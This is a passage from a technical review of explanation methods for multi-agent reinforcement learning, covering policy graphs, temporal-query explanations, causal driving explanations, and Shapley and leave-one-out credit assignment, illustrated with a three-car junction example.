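While B and C are learning, A's surroundings keep changing even if the road stays the same, a problem known as non-stationarity. A's Q-values from early in training reflect how B and C behaved then, so an explanation based on those values can soon be out of date. The problem largely goes away when training ends and the policies stay fixed, but it returns whenever someone retrains one of the cars.

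The team's reward may not reveal how each agent's behaviour changes during training. *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* (Khlifi, Singh and colleagues, 2023) therefore tracked how random each agent's choices were, how far its policy moved at each update and how often it used each action. In the multi-robot warehouse, agents trained with two successful algorithms relied heavily on one action, while those trained with a failing algorithm did not. This difference suggests that the failure may have another cause besides the rare rewards that earlier researchers blamed.

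In Level-Based Foraging, Khlifi and colleagues found that one algorithm seemed to get stuck for more than a million steps. They suspect the cause is a built-in limit on how far each update can change the policy, but their plots come from a single training run. Their measurements also can't show which teammate an agent was adapting to. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) tracks training using metrics based on logical descriptions of behaviour, and treats the causes of non-stationarity as a separate question to explain.

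### Attempts to adapt the tools

Maliha and Hougen (2025), in *MAGIC-MASK*, extend StateMask, a single-agent tool for finding the moments when an agent's choice matters. Each agent gets a second network, called a mask, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 at every step. If the number is above 0.5, the agent follows its policy. Otherwise, it acts at random. The mask's goal is to keep the reward with random actions, R(masked), close to the normal reward, R(normal):

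$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|R_{\text{normal}} - R_{\text{masked}}|\,\bigr]$$

The mask could achieve this by never allowing a random action, so another term keeps its average output near 0.5. The mask then has to keep the agent's own policy in the critical states, which are those where a random action would do the most damage. Agents also share the critical states they have found so that they don't all explore the same ones.

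Sharing seems to save time. In simulated motorway driving, MAGIC-MASK reached its target reward in about 1.6 million steps, compared with 2.0 million for a method like StateMask. To check the explanations, Maliha and Hougen made agents act at random in the states each method had marked as critical. A larger fall in reward means the method identified critical states better, and reward fell by 15.0% for MAGIC-MASK and 12.1% for StateMask.

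These results warrant caution. Maliha and Hougen state that a larger fall is better, but then say their method has the smallest fall, which contradicts their own figures. They describe the shared states in one place as those where the agent acts at random and in another as those where it follows its policy. For each competing method, one measure of how much the random actions change a policy has exactly the same values in Connect 4, Pong, a card game and motorway driving, which would be a remarkable coincidence in such different tasks.

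Even if its results are right, MAGIC-MASK leaves most of the multi-agent problem unsolved. In Pong, each agent plays in its own copy of the game, so the agents share information but can't affect each other's games. The team's list of critical states is just the agents' individual lists combined, so it can't record cases where an outcome would change only if two agents both acted differently. The method's "fidelity between agents" score measures how similarly the agents behave, not how faithful the explanations are. Maliha and Hougen tested teams of at most four agents and did not test whether the explanations helped people.

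Key-feature activation makes the policy itself readable. In *Interpreting multi-agent reinforcement learning decisions via key feature activation*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) replace the usual network with one that links features of an agent's state to its actions through linear combinations. They report that their agents outperformed the original versions in simulated tasks, and they evaluated how faithful the explanations were.

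This removes the need for a surrogate model. If car A had such a policy, an engineer could see directly that it links "car on the right" to "wait". But the policy links only A's observations to A's own action, so the engineer would still have to examine all three cars together to find the loop that stopped them.

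## Why did an agent take this action and not another?

People who ask why an agent did something often expected it to do something else. An engineer who asks why car B waited probably thought it would go, so a useful answer explains how this situation differs from those in which B does go. For a whole team, one way to find the difference is to record what all the agents do over many simulated episodes, describe each moment with a few named features, build a graph from these descriptions, and search it for the difference. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed this approach from earlier work on single robots.

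### From a trained team to a graph

Their example has a drone and two ground robots in a grid world with a victim, a fire and an obstacle. Rescuing the victim takes the drone and one ground robot, removing the obstacle takes both ground robots, and any of the three can fight the fire. The method builds the graph in three steps:

1. A person chooses features that are either true or false. Here there are six: whether an agent has detected each of the three tasks, and whether it has completed each of them.
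2. The trained team runs in the simulator, and the method turns every situation into a pattern of true and false values for all three robots. Each pattern is a state in the graph.
3. Each observed step becomes an arrow from one state to the next, labelled with the joint action. The method estimates the arrow's probability by counting.

Six features and three robots allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, patterns. The trained team produced only 63 of them, connected by 577 transitions.

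That is still too much to read, so the summary shows only the most probable path from the start to the completion of all tasks. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a standard shortest-path algorithm can then find the best path:

$$\max \prod_t P_t \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \min \sum_t -\log P_t$$

The method keeps only the steps at which an agent completes a task. The resulting three-column chart shows the drone and the second ground robot rescuing the victim, then both ground robots removing the obstacle, then the drone fighting the fire.

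The most probable path may not be very probable. This one has eight states and so seven transitions. If each transition had a probability of 80%, the team would follow the whole path in only about 21% of episodes.

### "When", "why not" and "what"

To answer "When does the drone rescue the victim?", the method divides the states into those where the drone sometimes rescues the victim and those where it never does. It then uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard way to simplify logical formulas, to find a short formula that is true of the first group and false of the second. A template turns the formula into a sentence.

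To answer a "why not" question, the method puts only the state the user asked about in one group and all the states where the agents do take the action in another. One such answer is that two robots don't remove an obstacle because neither has detected it. "What" questions are simpler because the method only has to find the states that match the user's conditions and report the most frequent relevant action.

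This would not explain the three-car standstill. The graph covers all three cars, but the simplification removes the other two links of the loop, so the shortest answer about A is still that there is a car on its right.

Boggess and colleagues found that answers for teams also tended to include irrelevant details. One answer was that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and the first ground robot either does not detect the fire or does not detect the obstacle. They therefore added a filter, for which a person lists the agents, features and combinations of actions that matter for each task. After filtering, the answer can be that the drone rescues the victim when it and a ground robot both detect the victim. This is much more useful, but the method did not discover the need to cooperate, because the person who wrote the filter had already specified that a rescue needs a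 ground robot.

The filter also saves time, because the running time of Quine-McCluskey grows exponentially with the number of features. With four search-and-rescue robots, the unfiltered method failed to answer a "when" question within an hour, while the filtered one took 0.03 seconds. The largest test, with 19 warehouse robots, took 3.9 seconds. However, training and evaluation ran for at most 10,000 steps. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, two warehouse robots needed about 30 million steps of training, so the team of 19 may have learned too little for explanations of its behaviour to be useful.

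In a user study, 116 people answered questions about search-and-rescue robots, using both the new explanations and simpler alternatives. A typical question asked them to apply an explanation to a new map. On average, they got 1.8 out of 2 questions right with the summary charts and 0.9 with animations of the same path. With filtered answers they got 5.2 out of 6 right, compared with 2.3 for unfiltered ones. They also rated the filtered answers higher than the unfiltered ones on all seven measures, including satisfaction and trust, but rated the charts significantly higher than the animations only for completeness. This is good evidence that people could use the explanations, but the study didn't test whether the explanations accurately described the network.

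### Asking about a whole plan

Sometimes a user expects a whole sequence of events, such as the robots removing an obstacle before they fight a fire. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, let the user write such a plan as a list of tasks, with the robots that should do each one. The method translates a plan with three tasks into this formula of temporal logic:

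$$P_{>0}\bigl[\Diamond(\tau_1 \wedge \Diamond(\tau_2 \wedge \Diamond\,\tau_3))\bigr]$$

The diamond means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". The formula is true if there is any chance that the team completes tasks τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ in that order. A probabilistic model checker, a program that exhaustively explores a graph of possible behaviour, tests whether the formula is true.

In their example, robots II and III normally fight the fire, then I and II remove the obstacle, then I and III rescue the victim. Suppose the user instead expected I and II to remove the obstacle, then I to rescue the victim alone, then II and III to fight the fire. The method proceeds like this:

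1. The model checker finds no path in the graph that fits the user's plan.
2. The team might be capable of the plan without having done it in the samples. The method therefore runs more simulations, starting from the states that have followed the plan furthest and have the fewest samples. There is still no fit.
3. The plan fails at its first task. The method compares the states where I and II complete the obstacle task with the other states. The separating formula includes II and III having fought the fire, so the first reason is that the fire must come before the obstacle.
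4. The method moves the fire to the front of the plan and checks again. Now the rescue fails. Robot III took part in the rescue in the sampled behaviour, so the second reason is that robot I needs III's help.
5. The method adds III to the rescue, the model checker finds a matching path, and the process ends. The corrected plan is the same as the team's normal one.

The word "must" in the first reason is too strong, because the graph shows that the fire came first in the samples but not why. The fire may block the way to the obstacle, or the team may have learned this order even though the reverse would work just as well. An engineer who wants to change the order needs to know which is true, and the method can't distinguish the two. If the samples contain no example of a task, the method reports only that fact. For a junction where all three cars always stop, it would report that no car had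 crossed, without giving a reason.

The verdicts also depend on the samples. The experiments used ten extra simulations of at most 50 steps each. If a plan had a 1% chance of appearing in each simulation, it would be absent from all ten about 90% of the time. Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that "infeasible" holds only with high probability, given enough sampling. They treat "feasible" as certain, because every step on the matching path occurred in the samples. But those steps may come from different episodes, in situations that share a pattern but differ in other ways, so the team might never complete the whole sequence.

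The method handled up to nine agents. Across 12 test cases, it took 0.8 to 24.4 seconds to confirm a feasible plan and 2.2 to 126.8 seconds to explain an infeasible one.

In the user study, 88 people saw the team's plan, an infeasible alternative and an explanation, and then judged whether a third plan was feasible. They averaged 3.1 correct answers out of 4 with the new explanations and 0.6 with a method adapted from single-agent research. The older method was a weak baseline, scoring below the 1.3 expected from guessing at random among "yes", "no" and "not sure". It explained only the first failure in each plan, and the sample question in the paper can't be answered correctly without knowing the second. Participants rated the new explanations significantly higher for understanding, satisfaction, detail and usefulness in answering the questions, but not for completeness, reliability or trust.

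### Teams without a shared clock

Both of these methods need a record of what the whole team was doing at each moment. When agents act separately and have no common clock, each agent's log records the order of its own tasks but not when they happened relative to other agents' tasks. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* addresses this with a Hasse diagram, in which arrows connect tasks only if the logs show their order.

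Suppose robot 1 does task A and then task C together with robot 2, while robot 3 does task B alone. B could have happened at any time. The answer to "When do robots 1 and 2 do C?" is then that A *must* be complete and B *may* need to be. This is more accurate than an answer that leaves B out or gives it a fixed place in the order.

For nine search-and-rescue robots with seven tasks, a diagram had eight nodes, compared with 534 for a set of single-agent graphs shown side by side. But each diagram covers one episode, while the single-agent graphs cover 100. All 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so none was typical of the team. Including uncertainty about the order of tasks can also make an explanation useless. With four warehouse robots and 19 tasks, the explanation of when they did a task contained 153 features, all qualified with "may".

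Two small user studies had encouraging results. In one, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the side-by-side graphs. In the other, 21 people did significantly better on "when", "why not" and "what" questions, and rated the answers higher on all seven measures. The participants were recruited through university mailing lists and were in their early twenties on average, so they may not represent operators.

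### Do the features capture the policy?

All these answers depend on features that people chose. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* offers one way to check how much of the behaviour such features capture. Inductive logic programming searches for short logical rules that fit a set of examples. Here, each example pairs an agent's observation with its action, and a person supplies the vocabulary for the rules. Under one such rule, a warehouse robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

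The rules look sensible, but they matched only about 30% of the two warehouse robots' actions at the end of training, up from about 8% at the start. Even this measure is lenient, because it counts how often the rules include the action the robot took and does not penalize them for including others. Rules for picking up or putting down a shelf did much better than rules for moving, perhaps because a robot can reach a shelf in many ways but has only one way to load it.

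The rules can also reveal differences between teammates. In a game where two agents defend a target from an adversary, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* found that the two defenders' rules differed from each other almost as much as from the adversary's. This is probably because each defender covered a different landmark. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that an explanation of one defender applies to the other.

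In *Intentional policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2026) ran a tougher test by letting the graph control the agent. The graph gives the probability of each action in each abstract state, so a program can use it instead of the network to choose actions. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. In one layout, the cooks are in separate areas, and one has to pass ingredients to the other over a counter.

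In this layout, a network trained to work with an imitation of a human player earned an average reward of 108 with its partner. A graph that described the pots, the item in the agent's hands and the way to each object earned nothing when it replaced the network. Adding the item in the partner's hands made no difference, but adding the partner's position restored the original reward. Someone could have used either of the first two graphs to give clear, confident answers about an agent that the graph did not accurately describe.

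Entropy, a standard measure of a graph's quality, would not have revealed this. It measures, in bits, how much uncertainty about the next action remains once the state is known, so lower is better. The graph with the item in the partner's hands had lower entropy (1.57 bits) than the graph with the partner's position (1.65 bits), but only the graph with the partner's position could be used to play the game.

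Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use a thought experiment about a traffic light to show how this can happen. An agent always drives on at green, never at red, and always turns left at yellow. The light is red 50% of the time, yellow 45% and green 5%. If the graph's only feature is whether the light is red, yellow and green become one state, and the graph gives a 90% probability of turning left at green. A feature for green would preserve the two behaviours that matter, but it has worse entropy (0.89 bits compared with 0.71) because green is rare. This matters for safety because dangerous situations are often rare too.

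The 2022 method's explanations come from samples of a module's behaviour, described in terms that somebody chose. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* is therefore too generous when it judges that people can rely on them because they come directly from the module that generates the behaviour. The scoresheet also points out that the answers describe likely paths rather than one particular run. An investigator who asks what a team did on the day of an accident could instead learn what it usually does.

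### Purposes

When people explain their own actions, they often give a purpose. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add purposes to the graph by having a person propose a desire, such as delivering soup. The method then calculates the probability that the agent will fulfil it from the current state:

$$I_d(s) = \sum_{p} P(p)\; P(\text{desired action} \mid \text{last state of } p)$$

Here p is any path from the current state s to one where the agent could fulfil the desire. "Intention" means only this probability. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the method gives the desire as the reason for an action that raises it. For example, when a cook moves up while holding a dish, SHAP lists features such as the dish in the cook's hands and the state of the pot, while the intention-based explanation is that moving up helps to deliver soup.

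A higher threshold makes the answers more reliable but less frequent. In one kitchen, with a threshold of 0.5, the method could attribute an intention to the agents only about 15% of the time. It could not explain the rest of their behaviour in terms of the proposed desires.

The graph also can't show the effects of an action that the agent never took in a given state, because it contains no record of the outcome. If car B never goes when a van hides the road, the recordings can't show whether going would have caused a crash. Finding out requires an experiment, usually in a simulator.

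### Driving among other road users

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses simulation to explain the decisions of one automated car in traffic. In the main example, the car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in front of it and slows down. The paper's method, CEMA, rewinds the scene to before the lane change and simulates 100 possible futures, in which the other vehicles may have different destinations and routes. It then compares the futures where the car changes lanes with those where it does not.

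This comparison gives two kinds of answer. For the purpose, CEMA calculates the average difference in each part of the car's reward, such as travel time or collisions:

$$\Delta_r = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid \text{lane change}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid \text{no lane change}\,]$$

The biggest difference is in travel time, so the car changes lanes to reach its destination sooner. To identify the mechanism, CEMA fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from what the vehicles are doing. The main factors are that the other vehicle is slower and decelerating. If the passenger asks why the other vehicle will be slower, the answer is that it will slow down and turn right.

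Other researchers start with an explicit causal model. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), for instance, builds a structural causal model of the computation that produces a single agent's policy. Gyevnar and colleagues avoid such models because in traffic they could become too large to manage and need frequent updates.

CEMA's answers agreed with expert explanations in four driving scenarios. It still found the same main causes in the lane-change scenario when the number of vehicles increased to 20, which gave 180 features.

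However, its claim to be causal is weaker. The formula for Δᵣ comes from randomised trials, but the car's planner chooses whether to change lanes in response to the traffic, not at random. Suppose the vehicle ahead slows down in 60 of the futures, and the car changes lanes and arrives in 20 seconds. In the other 40, the vehicle keeps its speed, and the car stays behind it and arrives in 18 seconds. Under the formula, changing lanes would appear to add two seconds, even if staying behind the slow vehicle would have taken 25 seconds. Simulating each future twice, once with the lane change and once without, would solve this problem.

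In the user study, 54 people wrote their own explanations of the car's behaviour, and 200 others rated the best of these alongside CEMA's. CEMA's scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was significant only when the raters did not know which explanations were CEMA's. Trust in automated vehicles rose a little after people read the explanations but stayed low. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people may prefer more cautious driving. If so, passengers may not be reassured to learn that the car did not give way because stopping would have taken longer, even if that explanation is accurate.

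The car in these tests used a planner with named manoeuvres, not a policy learned with MARL. The researchers also translated each question into code by hand. They suggest that a trained joint policy could serve as the simulator, which would let the method work for cars A, B and C, but only one at a time.

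## Which agent deserves credit for the team's result?

Researchers work out what an agent contributed to a shared reward by replacing its learned policy with a baseline policy and measuring how much the team's result changes. The answer depends on what the baseline policy does and whether the other agents keep their learned policies.

### Dividing twelve seconds

Suppose the three cars at the junction save 12 seconds when all of them use their learned policies. The baseline policy is a cautious one: stop, then cross only when the junction is empty. An engineer runs the simulator with every combination of learned and cautious cars:

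| Cars using their learned policies | Seconds saved (v) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 2 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 10 |
| A and C | 2 |
| B and C | 2 |
| A, B and C | 12 |

The simplest measure is the leave-one-out contribution, which is how much the team loses when one agent alone switches to the baseline:

$$L_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Here N is the whole team. A contributes 12 − 2 = 10 seconds, B also contributes 10, and C contributes 12 − 10 = 2. These add up to 22 seconds, although the cars saved only 12. A and B achieve little without each other, so each gets full credit for what they achieve together.

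The Shapley value avoids this double counting by averaging what each car adds over all the orders in which the cars could switch from cautious to learned:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **5.67** | **5.67** | **0.67** |

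Apart from rounding, the averages add up to 12. The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

S is a group (or coalition) of agents other than i, |S| is its size, and n is the number of agents in the team. The fraction is the share of orderings of the team in which exactly the members of S come before agent i.

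The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the full team's result minus the result when every agent follows the baseline.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition scores zero.
- Additivity: if the result is the sum of two parts, such as time saved by cars and time saved by pedestrians, an agent's score is the sum of its scores for the two parts.

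Leave-one-out also satisfies the last three, so the case for preferring the Shapley value rests on efficiency. Efficiency matters for dividing up a reward, but it matters less to an engineer deciding whether to switch off C's learned policy. With the policy off, the team would lose 2 seconds, which is C's leave-one-out contribution, not its Shapley value of 0.67.

We cannot answer both questions here with a single score, because A adds 2 seconds on its own, 8 alongside B, and 10 alongside both B and C. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves that one number per agent can be right for every coalition only if the agents do not interact.

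### Predators and apple pickers

Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, used Shapley values to explain teams that had already finished training. For each agent, their method picks a random coalition, runs one episode with the agent and one without it, and averages the difference in reward over M such pairs:

$$\hat{\phi}_i = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \bigl(r^m_{+i} - r^m_{-i}\bigr)$$

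In the first test, three equally fast predators chased one prey. Some predators caught the prey more often than others, and their estimated Shapley values ranked them in the same order. These estimates were within about 5% of the exact values on average. When the researchers gave the predators different speeds, the fastest got the highest estimate and the slowest got one near zero.

These cases were easy because counting catches would have given the same ranking. Credit is harder to assign when one predator drives the prey towards another, and the number of catches is then a poor check on the scores.

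A second environment, Harvest, provided a better test. Six agents pick apples, and a tree stops producing if they strip it bare. Five agents had similar scores, while the sixth scored close to zero and seemed to wander without picking anything. When Heuillet and colleagues removed the sixth agent, the team still earned about 450 and the other agents' scores barely changed.

The experiment confirmed the prediction based on the score. But a score near zero doesn't always mean that a team can do without an agent, because the agent's contributions can also average out to zero if it helps some coalitions and hinders others.

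### A faster measure

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, proposed a cheaper score based on leave-one-out. At every time step, their method makes one copy of the simulator per agent. In each copy, one agent does nothing while the others act as normal. The agent's importance is the average difference in the team's reward at that step:

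$$I_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(r^t - r^t_{-i}\bigr)$$

This took 0.17 seconds per time step with 20 agents and 1.7 seconds with 50, while exact Shapley values took more than two hours with 20 agents. For teams of two to four agents in Level-Based Foraging and the multi-robot warehouse, the two measures had an average correlation of 0.96 to 0.97. Their rankings differed slightly more in a simplified version of SMAC, where agreement fell to about 90% for two units of the same type.

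The high correlation doesn't mean the scores match, because correlation ignores scale. At the junction, leave-one-out and Shapley scores correlate perfectly, although one set adds up to 22 and the other to 12. Mahjoub and colleagues also calculated both measures one step at a time, so neither captures benefits that arrive later. If a warehouse robot moves aside and this lets a teammate make a delivery ten steps later, the first robot gets no credit for moving.

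Mahjoub and colleagues used the score to study why one algorithm, MAA2C, did better than another, MAPPO, in a foraging task. They found that importance was spread more evenly among the MAA2C agents and suggest that this may explain the difference. But the comparison comes from a single training run, and the even spread could be a result of learning the task well.

*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared leave-one-out with Shapley values in teams of language models. These are not MARL teams, but the calculation is the same. The two methods ranked agents fairly similarly, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on how the researchers removed or changed an agent. Shapley values needed 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) as leave-one-out.

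Agreement was much lower, at 0.10 to 0.50, on a set of office tasks where two agents had the same role. Each could cover for the other, so removing either one made little difference. This is a serious weakness of leave-one-out for safety. If two drones watch the same road and either would spot an obstacle, both score zero, even though losing both would leave the road unwatched. The Shapley value would split the credit between them.

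Some work does not clearly separate Shapley values from leave-one-out scores. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which is about training teams of language models, presents the Shapley formula but approximates it by masking one agent at a time in a completed run. This leave-one-out calculation produces scores that need not add up to the team's result.

### Credit as a training signal

Shapley values can also guide training. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that replaces some agents' actions with a default, measures how a centralised critic's estimate changes, and trains each agent using its approximate Shapley value. The method samples only five coalitions per agent at each step.

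On the hardest of six StarCraft II maps, the method won 20% of battles, compared with 5% for the next-best method and none for the other five methods. On another map it won 60%, while QMIX won 90%. Li, Kuang and colleagues think individual skill mattered more than cooperation there, because every unit needed to learn to attack the same powerful enemy first. Win rates measure how well the credits work for training, but they don't measure how accurately the credits describe each agent's contribution.

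More elaborate schemes for assigning credit are not always more useful. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared several schemes for a team of language models working on medical cases. The Shapley-style scheme tended to reward agents for reviewing each other's work and reaching consensus, which had little influence on the decisive steps. A leave-one-out scheme identified those steps better.

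### Credit without a reward

Sometimes an engineer has the agents' policies but no reward or critic to measure the result. Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose giving an agent credit when its action makes its teammates more certain about what to do. They measure a teammate's certainty as

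$$\text{certainty} = \log |\mathcal{A}| - H$$

where |𝒜| is the number of available actions and H is the entropy of the teammate's policy. If B is equally likely to go or wait, its certainty is zero. If C then slows down and B's probability of going rises to 90%, B's certainty rises to 0.53 bits, and C gets the credit. The method processes the agents' actions one after another in random orders and averages these changes, much as the Shapley value does.

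In Level-Based Foraging, one agent moved next to an apple, which made its teammates more certain about where to go and raised the critics' estimates of future reward. But Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that greater certainty can reflect either a helpful or a harmful contribution, so someone still has to judge which it is. In a game of tag, the prey became more certain as predators approached, probably because it had to flee. At the junction, C could make A and B almost certain to brake by driving straight at them.

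### What replaces the missing agent?

All the reward-based scores depend on the baseline. Suppose the engineer replaces C with a car that goes or waits at random, and the team loses 5 seconds. C's leave-one-out contribution rises from 2 to 17, although C has not changed.

Heuillet and colleagues tried three replacements: an agent that does nothing, one that acts at random, and one that copies the actions of a randomly chosen teammate. In Harvest, the scores with idle and random replacements differed by 73.1 on average. That is nearly as much as the average agent earned, since the team of six earned about 450 in total, or 75 each.

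They recommend the idle replacement where the environment allows it, arguing that random agents do damage and so lower everyone's scores. But by the efficiency axiom, exact Shapley values add up to the team's reward minus the reward with replacements alone, so worse replacements raise the total. The scores are more likely lower because random agents pick some apples by accident, while idle agents pick none.

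Mahjoub and colleagues point out that an idle agent can still get in the others' way, so doing nothing is not neutral either. For a moving car, doing nothing could mean holding its speed or stopping. For a gantry on Interstate 24, it could mean showing a blank sign, the previous speed limit or the legal maximum. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) raises the same problem for input features and warns that a neutral baseline may not exist. The axioms can't settle the choice, because they specify how to divide the result only after someone has defined each coalition's result.

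The best response is to choose a baseline that fits the question. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) describes three baselines for scoring a single agent's actions over time. A random baseline measures how much better the agent did than chance, and a fixed reference policy measures its improvement over that policy. Using the agent's own policy shows whether a particular action mattered compared with what the agent usually does. For a safety decision, the most useful baseline is often whatever would take over from the agent, such as a car's emergency stop or the older rule-based algorithm on Interstate 24.

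An agent's credit depends just as much on which result is measured. Lu and colleagues studied a team of language models that gives medical advice, replacing the model behind one agent at a time. The agents' ranking for diagnostic accuracy was almost the reverse of their ranking for ethical reasoning. Replacing the models behind three agents raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing accuracy, while removing three agents lowered it by 4.6 points. The car that contributes most to saving time might also contribute most to near misses, so an engineer would need to calculate the two sets of scores separately.

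### Unfamiliar teammates

Replacing agents can also put the remaining ones in situations they never met in training. Agent A learned to cross alongside the trained version of B, which moves off promptly. If B is replaced by a cautious version that stops, A may keep waiting for it to move. The low value of 2 seconds for A on its own may therefore reflect A's lack of training for this situation as well as the loss of B's help.

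The problem is worse for Shapley values than for leave-one-out, because in many coalitions most of the team is replaced. It also affects scores that rely on a critic. Li, Kuang and colleagues represent a missing action with a vector of zeros, which may not correspond to any action the critic was trained on, so the critic's estimate could be badly wrong.

Using each agent's own policy as its baseline keeps behaviour closer to what the other agents have encountered. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* describes a version of this that averages over the actions the missing agent might have taken under its current policy. This also works for systems that would stop running without one of their agents. However, it can't show what an agent contributes simply by being present.

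In some cases, the unfamiliar situations are worth studying for their own sake. If A, B and C come from different manufacturers, A will sometimes meet cars that behave unlike its training partners. Its results with cautious cars are then useful evidence about safety, even if they are a poor guide to its contribution to the original team.

### The number of coalitions

Three cars can form eight coalitions, and each extra agent doubles the number. The 34 westbound gantries on Interstate 24 can form 2³⁴, or about 17 billion. Evaluating each coalition takes many simulated runs because traffic varies.

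Sampling makes the calculation possible but introduces error. At the junction, the amount A adds varies between 2 and 10 seconds, depending on the order. With five randomly chosen orders, the typical error in A's score of 5.67 would be about 1.7 seconds. With 100 orders, it would be about 0.4 seconds. The randomness of the traffic would add further error.

When coalitions are sampled, drawing a random order and taking the agents that come before A gives the Shapley value on average. Drawing every coalition with equal probability instead gives values of 5.5, 5.5 and 0.5, which add up to 11.5 rather than 12.

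Sampling can still be slow. Heuillet and colleagues needed about ten hours on a six-core desktop processor to estimate the scores for five agents in Harvest with M = 1,000. Sampling saved little in the predator-prey test, taking 6,000 episodes compared with 8,000 for the exact calculation, because three predators have only eight coalitions. Sampled estimates also have to start from scratch whenever the policy changes, as Beechey and Şimşek note for input features.

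*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a model to satisfy the Shapley axioms directly, which avoids learning a separate value for many coalitions. Another shortcut is to ask a language model to predict how a team would do without one of its members. When Lu and colleagues tested this on planning tasks in Minecraft, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because they were too optimistic.

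### Averages and accidents

A Shapley value averaged over many episodes can't identify which agent caused a particular accident. Agent C might save the team a little time in 999 episodes and cause a collision in the next, yet still have a positive average score. Because episodes differ in their starting conditions and chance events, Heuillet and colleagues recommend treating the scores as a first ranking of the agents, not as an explanation of any particular episode or action.

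Measuring crashes instead of seconds would help only partly. If the team crashes once in 10,000 episodes, a sample of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no crash. Even with enough crashes for reliable scores, each score would be a car's average effect on the crash rate. An investigator looking into one collision has to reconstruct that episode, keep its chance events the same and ask what would have happened if one car had acted differently.

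## How did one agent's action change the outcome through the others?

Replaying a recorded episode with one action changed produces a counterfactual, in which the other agents also respond to the change. If car C had braked earlier, cars A and B would have driven differently too, and their responses might have affected the outcome more than C's braking.

### Replaying an episode

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which calculates it from its direct causes and a noise term that represents chance. Given values for all the noise terms, the model produces exactly one episode. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value, such as "B brakes hard", and leaves the rest unchanged.

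Suppose B brakes gently on a wet road and hits a cyclist. In tests, gentle braking stops the car in time on 50% of such occasions and hard braking on 80%. A simple model explains this with one noise term, the slipperiness u, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Gentle braking works if u is below 0.5, and hard braking works if u is below 0.8. The counterfactual then takes three steps:

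1. Infer the noise. Gentle braking failed, so u was at least 0.5.
2. Change the action. Replace gentle braking with hard braking.
3. Replay the episode. Hard braking works for values of u from 0.5 to 0.8, which is 60% of the remaining range.

The probability that hard braking would have prevented this collision is therefore 60%, not 80%, because the collision is evidence that the road was slippery.

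Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, build this kind of model for a whole team. They start from a multi-agent Markov decision process, which resembles a Dec-POMDP except that every agent sees the full state. Two kinds of equation describe it:

$$S_t = f\bigl(S_{t-1}, A_{1,t-1}, \dots, A_{n,t-1}, U^S_t\bigr) \qquad A_{i,t} = f_i\bigl(S_t, U_{i,t}\bigr)$$

Each state depends on the previous state, noise and all the agents' previous actions. Each agent's action depends on the current state and on noise, because a policy may choose at random. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) adds variables for what each agent observes and remembers, so the approach also works for a Dec-POMDP.

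A recording rarely reveals the noise exactly. The method therefore draws many sets of noise values that fit the recording, typically 100, and replays the episode with each. The average change in the outcome Y is the total counterfactual effect of the new action:

$$\text{total effect} = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \text{ with the new action} \mid \text{recorded episode}\,] - Y_{\text{recorded}}$$

### The effect through the other agents

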